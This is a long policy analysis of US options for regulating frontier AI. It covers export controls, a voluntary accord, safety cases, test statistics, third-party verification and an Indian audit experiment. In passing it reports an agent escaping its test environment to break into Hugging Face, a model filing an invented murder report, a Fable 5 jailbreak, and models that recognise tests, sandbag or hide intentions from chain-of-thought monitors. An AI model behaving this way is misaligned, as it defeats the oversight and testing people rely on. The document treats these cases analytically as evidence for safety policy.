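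The ban on superintelligence would probably not apply, because a model can help with pathogens without matching people at most other tasks. Still, the sponsors cite AI-designed viruses as a reason for their bill. The pause might keep the developer from training a successor, but this model is already finished, and it is unclear whether a pause on "development" would stop its release.

The AI Kill Switch Act would allow the release as long as the developer could shut the model down. The company would also have to be able to suspend an account that looked dangerous, which might stop a novice partway through. But the homeland security secretary could not give any order until a covered incident had occurred. If the first sign of trouble was ten deaths, shutting down the model would protect people from the next attacker, but the first attacker would still have the information the model had provided.

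## The case against new federal requirements

The last of the six approaches leaves safety measures to the companies and relies on existing law if those measures fail. President Trump prefers this approach and has ruled out federal AI regulation, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* His administration does want a federal law to replace varying state rules with a "minimally burdensome national standard," which Trump called for in a December 2025 order (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists protecting children and supporting creators among the topics of his March legislative framework, but does not list catastrophic risk.

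Someone who takes catastrophic risk from AI seriously can still think that requiring developers to prove their safety measures would do more harm than good. The best arguments against such a requirement don't depend on calling warnings about AI a "hoax", as Trump has, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

### The main objections

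Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management, thinks existing law gives developers reasons to be careful. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he points to product-liability and corporate-responsibility laws. Trump's June executive order also tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecution works better against a person who deliberately misuses a model than in the case of an escaped agent, because the main federal hacking statute generally requires intent, and OpenAI did not intend its agent to break into Hugging Face. Liability also deters too little when the damage would exceed what the company is worth.

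Another objection is that nobody can disprove a speculative harm. However many tests a developer runs, someone may later find a way around the model's safeguards, so an official who wanted certainty could refuse every model. White House officials came close to this in June. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), they said Anthropic could bring back two suspended models only if it guaranteed that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts doubted that any company could meet that demand.

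The objection is right that developers cannot prove absolute safety, but the main proposals in Congress ask for less, such as reasonable precautions or an acceptable level of risk. The June dispute ended on similar terms when Anthropic blocked the technique that had worried officials and the government lifted its order. Still, a vaguely worded statute would let an official demand proof of absolute safety again.

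Critics also fear giving the government a veto. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* quotes Dean Ball, the main author of the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, calling the Hawley–Blumenthal bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". That is an exaggeration, since the Energy Department could delay a release but not refuse one. But the bill also tells the department to recommend ways of managing or preventing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". A company has a strong reason to comply with officials who might recommend nationalizing it, even if they have no formal veto.

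Small developers may find compliance harder than large ones. In the National Artificial Intelligence Association's *Response to WH Executive Order*, Caleb Max, who heads the industry group, insists that any framework "work for companies of all sizes". If an audit cost $5 million a year, it would take 10 percent of revenue at a company that brings in $50 million, but only 0.1 percent at one that brings in $5 billion. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem by requiring audits only of developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill selects models by computation alone, and its minimum fine of $1 million a day would equal the smaller company's annual revenue after 50 days. Few companies that small can afford to train a frontier model today, but more will be able to as computation gets cheaper.

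A duty to prove adequate safeguards would be hard for developers of open models to meet, whatever their size. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cite its filters, monitoring and identity checks as evidence of precaution, but it loses control of these if it publishes the weights. The duty might therefore rule out open release of the most advanced models, which would hurt the researchers and startups that build on open models. Supporters would reply that open releases most need proof beforehand, because they cannot be undone.

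### Delay and competition with China

Kupor said in an interview that there is "no magical kill switch" that would stop adversaries from advancing if the United States slowed down. This argument has already changed policy. Roll Call reported in *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) that Trump backed away from an earlier version of the June order because of concerns about regulation. According to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, that version had a 90-day review period, and industry leaders argued that it would slow American companies relative to China. The review period in the final order is 30 days.

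The effect of a delay depends on what the developer may do while it waits. Suppose a company finishes a model every six months and each must wait three months for approval. If only the release has to wait, the company can train the next model in the meantime, so each model reaches customers three months late and the delay never grows. If the company also needs approval to use a model internally, and needs each model to build the next, each generation takes nine months instead of six, and the company is a year behind by the fourth.

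Competition with China is a much stronger objection to the waiting periods Amodei suggested, or to the SAFE AI Act's testing before internal use, than to a review before release. Even a short delay costs revenue that could pay for research, and critics add that approval has slowed innovation in medicine. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) nevertheless argue that the United States can regulate AI at home without stifling competition, as China and European states do.

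### What the administration offers instead

The June order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, creates a voluntary review. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to qualify. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to trusted partners. The order sets deadlines for federal agencies but requires nothing of developers. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), still considers it the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release.

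On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangers including cyberattacks and biological threats, and to set up an internal team that checks whether the controls work, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). An outside auditor then assesses the controls, and an independent board committee oversees the process. The accord has no penalties and does not require companies to publish the audits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that companies choose their own testing methods.

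Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and Kupor is its vice chair. Six days later, the Force told companies to report rogue agents to federal authorities immediately or face the consequences, according to *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber. Anthropic had just disclosed that one of its models reported an invented murder to the Philadelphia police, and that the company waited more than two months to tell them. The report describes the Force's instruction as the start of mandatory accountability but cites no legal basis for it.

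On 3 December the Force met the signatories to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced that the companies had "agreed" to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. The 31 December date is part of a voluntary agreement, though news reports may call it a deadline.

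| Measure | What developers are supposed to do | Binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Offer the government early access to models with advanced cyber abilities | No |
| Export-control letter, 12 June | Anthropic must get a license before giving foreign nationals access to two models | Yes, until the government withdrew it on 30 June |
| Accord, 29 September | Set up controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | No |
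| Reporting instruction, 10 October | Report rogue agents immediately | Unclear, with no legal basis reported |
| Dates agreed on 3 December | Hire an auditor by 31 December and adopt minimum standards by 31 January | No |

The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman sits on the Force, might still bring a deception case against a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor. But companies could avoid that risk by making fewer or weaker claims.

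### The June export controls

The order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 is the clearest example of what the government can do without a new law. The Commerce Department's letter, which arrived on 12 June, also covered the more powerful Mythos 5. The department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic took both models offline within hours, and customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

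Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury secretary about a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had found only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that recalling models over such a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government treated every company that way.

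The department's legal authority for its action is also doubtful. It used a type of letter that can impose a license requirement on a single company immediately, without public rulemaking. Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers the legal framework plausible, but the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more skeptical. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but restricted every foreign national. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 also receives an answer, not the model's weights or code, so it is hard to call that an export of the model. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if existing law clearly covered it.

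No court settled the question. Legion, a US legal technology company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June, claiming "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion dropped the case after the government withdrew the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that his department "reserves the right to reevaluate", so it could issue another order under the same untested legal theory.

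Judges have disagreed over the Pentagon's separate decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California found that the label was "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided appeals court in Washington later ruled that the Pentagon was justified in excluding the company's models. Officials may have had good security reasons in June, but neither Anthropic nor the public could check them against a published standard.

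Opponents of a new law can argue that the episode shows existing powers are enough, since the government took two models off the market in an evening. Supporters of a new law see that speed as the problem. Representative Trahan described the administration's method as "No law. No process. No oversight." Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, says the country lacks both a standard way to evaluate models and proportionate remedies for the problems it finds. The voluntary review did not fill this gap, although the US and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to the think tank CEPA.

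The episode also shows that two of the objections to new law conflict. If existing powers are broad enough to stop any dangerous model, officials already have the veto that critics fear, and Congress can't prevent its abuse by doing nothing. Ball and the R Street Institute are at least consistent, because they also criticized the government's conduct in June. Ball complained that its approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself". But Congress would have to pass a new law limiting existing powers to protect companies from an arbitrary veto.

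### Competition and voluntary restraint

Senator Schiff's main reply to the administration is that competition makes "voluntary self-regulation difficult to sustain", MeriTalk reports. Competition has not yet put the accord to a hard test, because hiring an auditor and forming a committee cost little and cause no delay. The test will come when an auditor finds a weakness that would take three months to fix while a rival is about to release its own model. The board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes the weakness, but the accord sets no deadline, and customers might never learn that the company had released its model without the fix.

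Companies do sometimes accept costs voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to help detect jailbreaks, which it says hurt it with customers. This is some evidence that reputation and fear of lawsuits matter, but keeping the data probably hurt Anthropic far less than a long delay would.

Rivals could solve the problem by agreeing to wait together, but antitrust law makes that risky. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development, and that the accord's regular meetings to set standards may raise similar concerns. A federal law requiring every developer to take the same precautions would largely avoid this risk, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than agreeing among themselves.

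### The pathogen case

The June order would probably not apply to the model in the hard case, because the NSA selects models by their cyber abilities. CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers do cover biological and chemical risks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), so CAISI's experts might test the model if its developer has signed an agreement. Under the accord, an outside auditor would check whether the developer's biosecurity controls work. Neither CAISI nor the auditor could block the release, so the developer could release the model even if the results were inconclusive.

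The developer would still have to worry about another export-control letter, but it could not know whether its test result would prompt one. In June, officials acted against Fable 5 over a disputed jailbreak but, Rozenshtein writes, reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. If the developer published the weights before a letter arrived, the Commerce Department might be unable to restrict them, because export rules exempt software already widely available.

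## What would count as proof that a model is safe enough

In the hard case, the developer has the same inconclusive test result under every approach discussed so far. Whether it could offer better evidence depends on what the law requires it to prove and how much testing can reveal about a model.

### Plans, precautions and remaining risk

A law might require a developer to prove that it followed its own safety plan, that its precautions were reasonable, or that the remaining risk is below some limit.

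Good records are enough to prove that a developer followed its plan. An auditor could take OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to California's frontier law and the EU's AI Act, and compare its promises with test logs, meeting minutes and release dates. How much this proves depends on how the plan is worded. In its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can approve or reject them. The records could show that the leaders considered the risk small enough, but not whether their judgment was correct.

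To show that its precautions were reasonable, a developer has to compare them with others it could have taken (see the section on the Senate proposal). It can do this without knowing exactly how dangerous its model is.

A limit on the remaining risk is much harder to meet. The law might require, for example, that the model have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would have to make this kind of judgment for very large developers. Nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe directly, so the developer has to argue that the risk is low enough based on things it can measure, such as how often its filters fail. Engineers in several dangerous industries set out arguments like this in a safety case.

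### What a safety case contains

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. A useful case also states which assumptions could be wrong and what would happen if they were.

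A safety case differs from a set of test results because it includes arguments. A test report might show that a model answered 40 percent of a set of virology questions correctly. In a safety case, the developer also has to explain why that score means a novice would get little help from the model in a laboratory, and a critic can then challenge that step. *Safety cases for frontier AI* gives this as one of the main benefits, since mistakes in a risk assessment are easier to find once the developer has written out the reasoning.

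### A safety case for the pathogen model

The developer in the hard case might claim that its model gives novices no serious help in making a pathogen when the company runs it on its own servers with the safeguards on. That claim would not cover published weights. The developer would also have to define "novice" and "serious help." In this example, a novice has at most two weeks of laboratory experience, and serious help means more than doubling the novice's chance of success. The doubling is an invented limit, and a regulator would have to choose a real one.

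The developer could support the claim in three ways.

| Argument | What the developer claims | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | Even without safeguards, the model would not double a novice's chance of success | Written biology tests and laboratory trials | A more skillful user, or one with better tools, might get more out of the model |
| Safeguards | The model and its filters refuse the requests that matter | Attempts by hired testers to get around them | Someone may find a trick that the testers missed |
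| Monitoring | Staff would notice a dangerous user and cut off access in time | Drills in which staff pose as attackers | The user may already have what he needs, or may spread his requests over several accounts |

The most reassuring argument is that a model is unable to cause catastrophic harm, because this would still hold if someone got past the filters or stole the weights. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out such an argument for cyberattacks. But this kind of argument works only while models are weak. *Safety cases for frontier AI* predicts that developers of much more dangerous systems will rely on safeguards, or on evidence that the system will not use its abilities to cause catastrophic harm.

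If a developer can't show that its model lacks dangerous capabilities, it has to rely on safeguards and monitoring to make the model safe enough. Suppose 1,000 novices try to misuse the model in a year. Safeguards that stop 95 percent of them leave 50, and monitoring that catches 80 percent of those in time leaves 10. This calculation holds only if the safeguards and the monitoring fail for different reasons. If both use the same software to recognize dangerous biology, a request that the software misses gets past both, and all 50 may get help. Reviewers should therefore spend as much time on how the defenses might fail together as on how well each one works.

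OpenAI learned in July from the Hugging Face break-in that a single defense can fail. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the break-in that the company should not rely on isolated test environments alone to contain its most capable models. It describes several layers of protection, so that others remain if one fails.

### The Nimrod safety case

A developer can also write a long and orderly safety case for a dangerous system. On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), written by the lawyer who led the official review of the accident, attributes the fire to fuel that leaked onto a hot pipe.

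The Nimrod had a safety case, but the review, published in 2009, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful one would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss. According to passages reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the people involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for 30 years, and writing the case became a "tick-box" exercise. Haddon-Cave told the "Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference that the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the work, which produced a large amount of paper describing the aircraft as safe when it "manifestly was not".

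A new AI model has no 30-year record to make people complacent, but its developer usually faces pressure from a launch date, investors and a rival about to release something similar. A developer that already wants to conclude its model is safe can choose favorable tests and lenient limits without lying. Haddon-Cave suggested renaming safety cases "risk cases." The British government accepted 80 of his review's 84 recommendations but rejected that one, according to a presentation by the Military Aviation Authority (2014), the regulator created after the review.

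Renaming safety cases would probably have changed little. It would help more if a developer had to state, before testing, which results would stop the release, and had to pay a separate team to argue that the model is dangerous. The review blamed the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case for doing it badly, and found that a good one would have saved the aircraft. That is a reason to use safety cases as well as a warning about them.

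### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a developer sends its model n dangerous requests and none gets through. If each request has a probability p of getting through, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes n independent trials without a failure, its developer can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million clean trials, or about 4.7 million in total if one fails.

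Whether such a low failure rate is necessary depends on how often attackers make dangerous requests. If they make 50,000 a year, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 lets 50 through each year, while a rate of 1 in 1 million lets one through about every 20 years.

At 10 cents each, three million automated requests would cost $300,000. Making them resemble real use is much harder than paying for them. The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that attackers will make the same sorts of requests as the testers. If a developer writes 1,000 requests and has a program reword each one 3,000 times, the developer may learn little more from the three million trials than from the original 1,000, and the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 in 1,000. Real attackers also look for weak points instead of asking at random, and once one of them publishes a trick that works, others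 can copy it.

Using several layers of protection can reduce the number of trials needed. If the filters and the monitoring each miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests, and their misses are unrelated, fewer than 1 in a million will get past both. In that case, 3,000 trials of each layer without a miss would be enough. But to confirm that the misses are unrelated, the developer would have to test both layers together, which takes many more trials.

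Aircraft makers, like AI developers, can't show by testing alone that failures are rare enough. Regulators expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no manufacturer can fly a prototype for that long. Manufacturers therefore combine component tests with well-understood physics. AI developers have no comparable theory that predicts when a model will fail, so they have to rely much more on testing.

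### The trial of novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a randomized trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless type of virus that scientists use to carry genes into cells.

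Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A gap that small could easily be due to chance. But 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded at growing human cells, against 55.3 percent of the others, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

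Given that range, the legal standard matters a great deal. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits the published figures well, the probability that the models more than doubled a novice's chance of success is roughly 13 percent. A developer that had to prove the models gave no serious help, as defined above, could win under a preponderance-of-the-evidence standard but would lose if it had to be 95 percent sure. If the government had to prove serious help, it would lose under either standard. But it could prove by a preponderance that the models gave *some* help, because Hong and colleagues put the probability of that at 85.5 percent.

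The trial was too small to settle whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, but the work turned out to be much harder. They calculate that, at the success rate they saw, their trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial with a 90 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent would need about 700 people.

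It is also unclear whether the trial overstates or understates the danger. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. But many may not have known how to use the models well, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyze. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video is better than text at teaching manual skills.

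The results appeared in February 2026, about six months after the last session, and they concern models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate. A developer writing a safety case in December 2026 could copy the method, but the trial provides little evidence about whether the developer's new model is safe.

### When OpenAI could not rule out a dangerous ability

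Cyber abilities should be easier to test than biological ones, because a computer can run an attack without a laboratory or volunteers. Even so, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical threshold. A model reaches that threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

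OpenAI itself treated an inconclusive result as a reason for more caution. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model for risky actions whenever it worked as an agent, including in training and tests. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that further tests had led the company to believe that Astra did meet the threshold.

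This one example shows that "cannot rule out" may be more than routine scientific caution, though it can't show that inconclusive results usually turn out badly. It also meant that OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra, its newest model, was unable to carry out serious cyberattacks, and had to rely on safeguards instead. Researchers had published a template for that inability argument less than two years earlier.

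Congress could make such a finding trigger stricter duties automatically, but developers would then have a reason to test less thoroughly or to describe the result differently. So the law would have to specify at least some of the tests, even if it left the rest to the developer.

### Models that recognize tests

Tests are also misleading if a model behaves differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. OpenAI's September guidelines advise developers to track how often this happens and to set thresholds that block a model from going further, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

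If a model can tell when it is being tested, the results can be much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a developer runs three million trials to check that a model won't try to escape its test environment, and the model recognizes 99 percent of them as tests and behaves well in those. Only the other 30,000 are evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the highest plausible failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000. The developer may not know which trials the model recognized, so it may be unable to correct for this. A model that deliberately did badly on a biology test would also make an inability argument look stronger than it is.

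A model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought, may help show whether it is safe. OpenAI considers a model easier to monitor if it writes down that it intends to cheat. But if the software that scores a model during training can read its reasoning and penalizes bad intentions, the model may learn not to write them down. The September guidelines therefore recommend hiding the reasoning from automated scorers.

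Failures in real use are another source of evidence. In July OpenAI reported that a model had taken unwanted actions during internal use that earlier evaluations had not captured. It then replayed a small set of those situations with new monitoring, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. This is useful evidence that the company had fixed known problems, but a monitor designed after a failure is likely to catch that failure and might do much worse on a new one.

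### What the EU and OpenAI ask for

The European Union already asks developers for something close to a safety case. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to the most advanced models. According to the law firm BCLP, developers that sign it must give the EU's AI Office a model report before they place such a model on the market. In the report, the developer must justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable, including its safety margins, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

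The chapter will also often require developers to use methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless they can conclusively rule out the risk with less advanced ones. This puts the burden of proof on developers that want to do less. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, considers the chapter's requirements far beyond current industry practice.

The developer still decides which risks are acceptable, but it has to explain its criteria. It does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model. The *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), which the AI testing nonprofit METR wrote from the point of view of an imaginary developer, shows how model reports could fit into a larger plan that also covers outside assessors and monitoring after release.

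On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to make their safety argument earlier, by producing structured documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities emerge in ways that make it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

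The EU's model report would have come too late for the Hugging Face break-in, which involved an unreleased model. Requiring a developer to finish documents before training continues might have prompted someone to ask what would happen if an agent got out. But The Indian Express notes that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model inside or outside the company. By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage. The company's own staff make those decisions, so how useful the decisions are to a regulator depends on whether outsiders can check them.

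Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities and a requirement that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior.

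Altman and Brockman suggest comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other evaluations. Perplexity is easy to measure on an agreed set of texts. But later training can make a model much better at hacking or biology without improving its perplexity, so the other evaluations would probably matter more.

### Whether weak science is a reason to wait

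People who want developers to wait say a company that can't tell whether its model would help with a pathogen should find out before selling it. The company chose to build the model and has little reason to pay for a 700-person trial if it can release the model without one. Altman and Brockman accept this reasoning for superintelligence, which they would rather never build than build and lose human control. They also want common standards, because OpenAI's pause in September put it at a competitive disadvantage.

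People who prefer flexible standards answer that a law demanding proof nobody can give would amount to a ban. A law that lists today's tests would soon be out of date, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* recommends safety cases partly because each developer can use the methods that suit its system. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls for mandatory national rules based on what models can do and favors "meaningful action over policy perfection". Agreed standards might also improve the science. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes the company's hope that they will create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". OpenAI would have to follow these rules, so it has an interest in keeping them workable.

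Both sides have a serious problem. A trial like the one in Cambridge takes months, so a developer that releases models every few months would always be waiting for results about an old one. Flexible standards would let a developer choose its own tests, argue its own case and decide that it had succeeded, much as happened with the Nimrod safety case.

Weak science seems a good reason for Congress to let developers choose how to argue that a model is safe, but not to leave the model unrestricted if the argument fails. Access could then grow with the evidence. If a model's safeguards pass 30,000 trials without a failure, their plausible failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The developer should then expect at most 0.1 failures from 1,000 sensitive requests by vetted users, who would be unlikely to do harm with the answers. If it opened the model to everyone and attackers made 50,000 dangerous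 requests, as many as five could get through. The developer in the hard case could start with vetted biologists and admit more people as the trials accumulated, but it could not publish the weights in stages like this.

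## Who checks the evidence

A developer that reports 30,000 trials without a failure may have chosen the easiest requests, so the result is weak evidence unless someone else can check how it ran the trials. Government staff, private verifiers hired by the developer, or outside evaluators working inside the company could do this. The table compares CAISI as it operates now, the verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic's arrangement with the testing nonprofit METR.

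| | CAISI | FRONTIER Act verifier | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the examiner | The administration | The developer, from those with a license | The developer |
| Who pays | Congress | The developer | Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially |
| Who can end the work | The administration, or a developer that withdraws access | The developer, by hiring another; the government, by revoking the license | The developer |
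| Access | Whatever the developer agrees to | Records, staff and systems, by law | Employee-like, by agreement |
| After a bad finding | CAISI cannot order a fix | The government gets the report and the developer must respond | METR publishes its assessment and the developer decides what to do |

### The government's own testers

The administration recently renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though the bills use the old name. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an AP story from November. If each evaluator cost a hypothetical $400,000 in pay and overhead, the budget would cover 25 people and leave nothing for computing. Tests are also getting more expensive. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*,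 by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, gives the example of several AI agents that cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits to evaluate on one benchmark.

The center's lack of money may be easier to fix than its lack of independence. In April the administration hired a director for the center and fired him within days, and his successor left in July. By August, members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, and two former officials told AP that staff had been asked to report informally to an office there. Critics fear that the White House could soften the center's findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring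 the center more money and influence. The critics have the stronger case if the findings will determine which models reach the market. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues that vetting is worthless to the public if the result depends on a developer's relationship with the president.

CAISI also has no power to make developers cooperate. CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that companies choose whether to grant access, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. CAISI can therefore evaluate only what they let it see.

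In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Obernolte that would write CAISI into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) puts the proposed funding at $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times the present budget. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Lau and colleagues report that the administration considered an alternative in July, a watchdog modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. The Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers, charges the firms it regulates, so it doesn't need an appropriation.

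### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies hire their own examiners comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had hired private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator each year. Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around $800, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

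The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
- Engineering colleges measured the pollution again for a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning the plant.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

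The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges checked a sample of those plants too, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports under each system with the colleges' own findings.

Auditors under the old system reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59 percent exceeded it. Across all pollutants, the new system cut the share of readings that falsely showed compliance from 29 percent to about 5 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The incentives therefore mattered more than the honesty of particular auditors.

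The plants responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Almost all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty plants that kept the old system, and it drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The evidence that auditors became more honest is therefore much stronger than the evidence on how much pollution fell.

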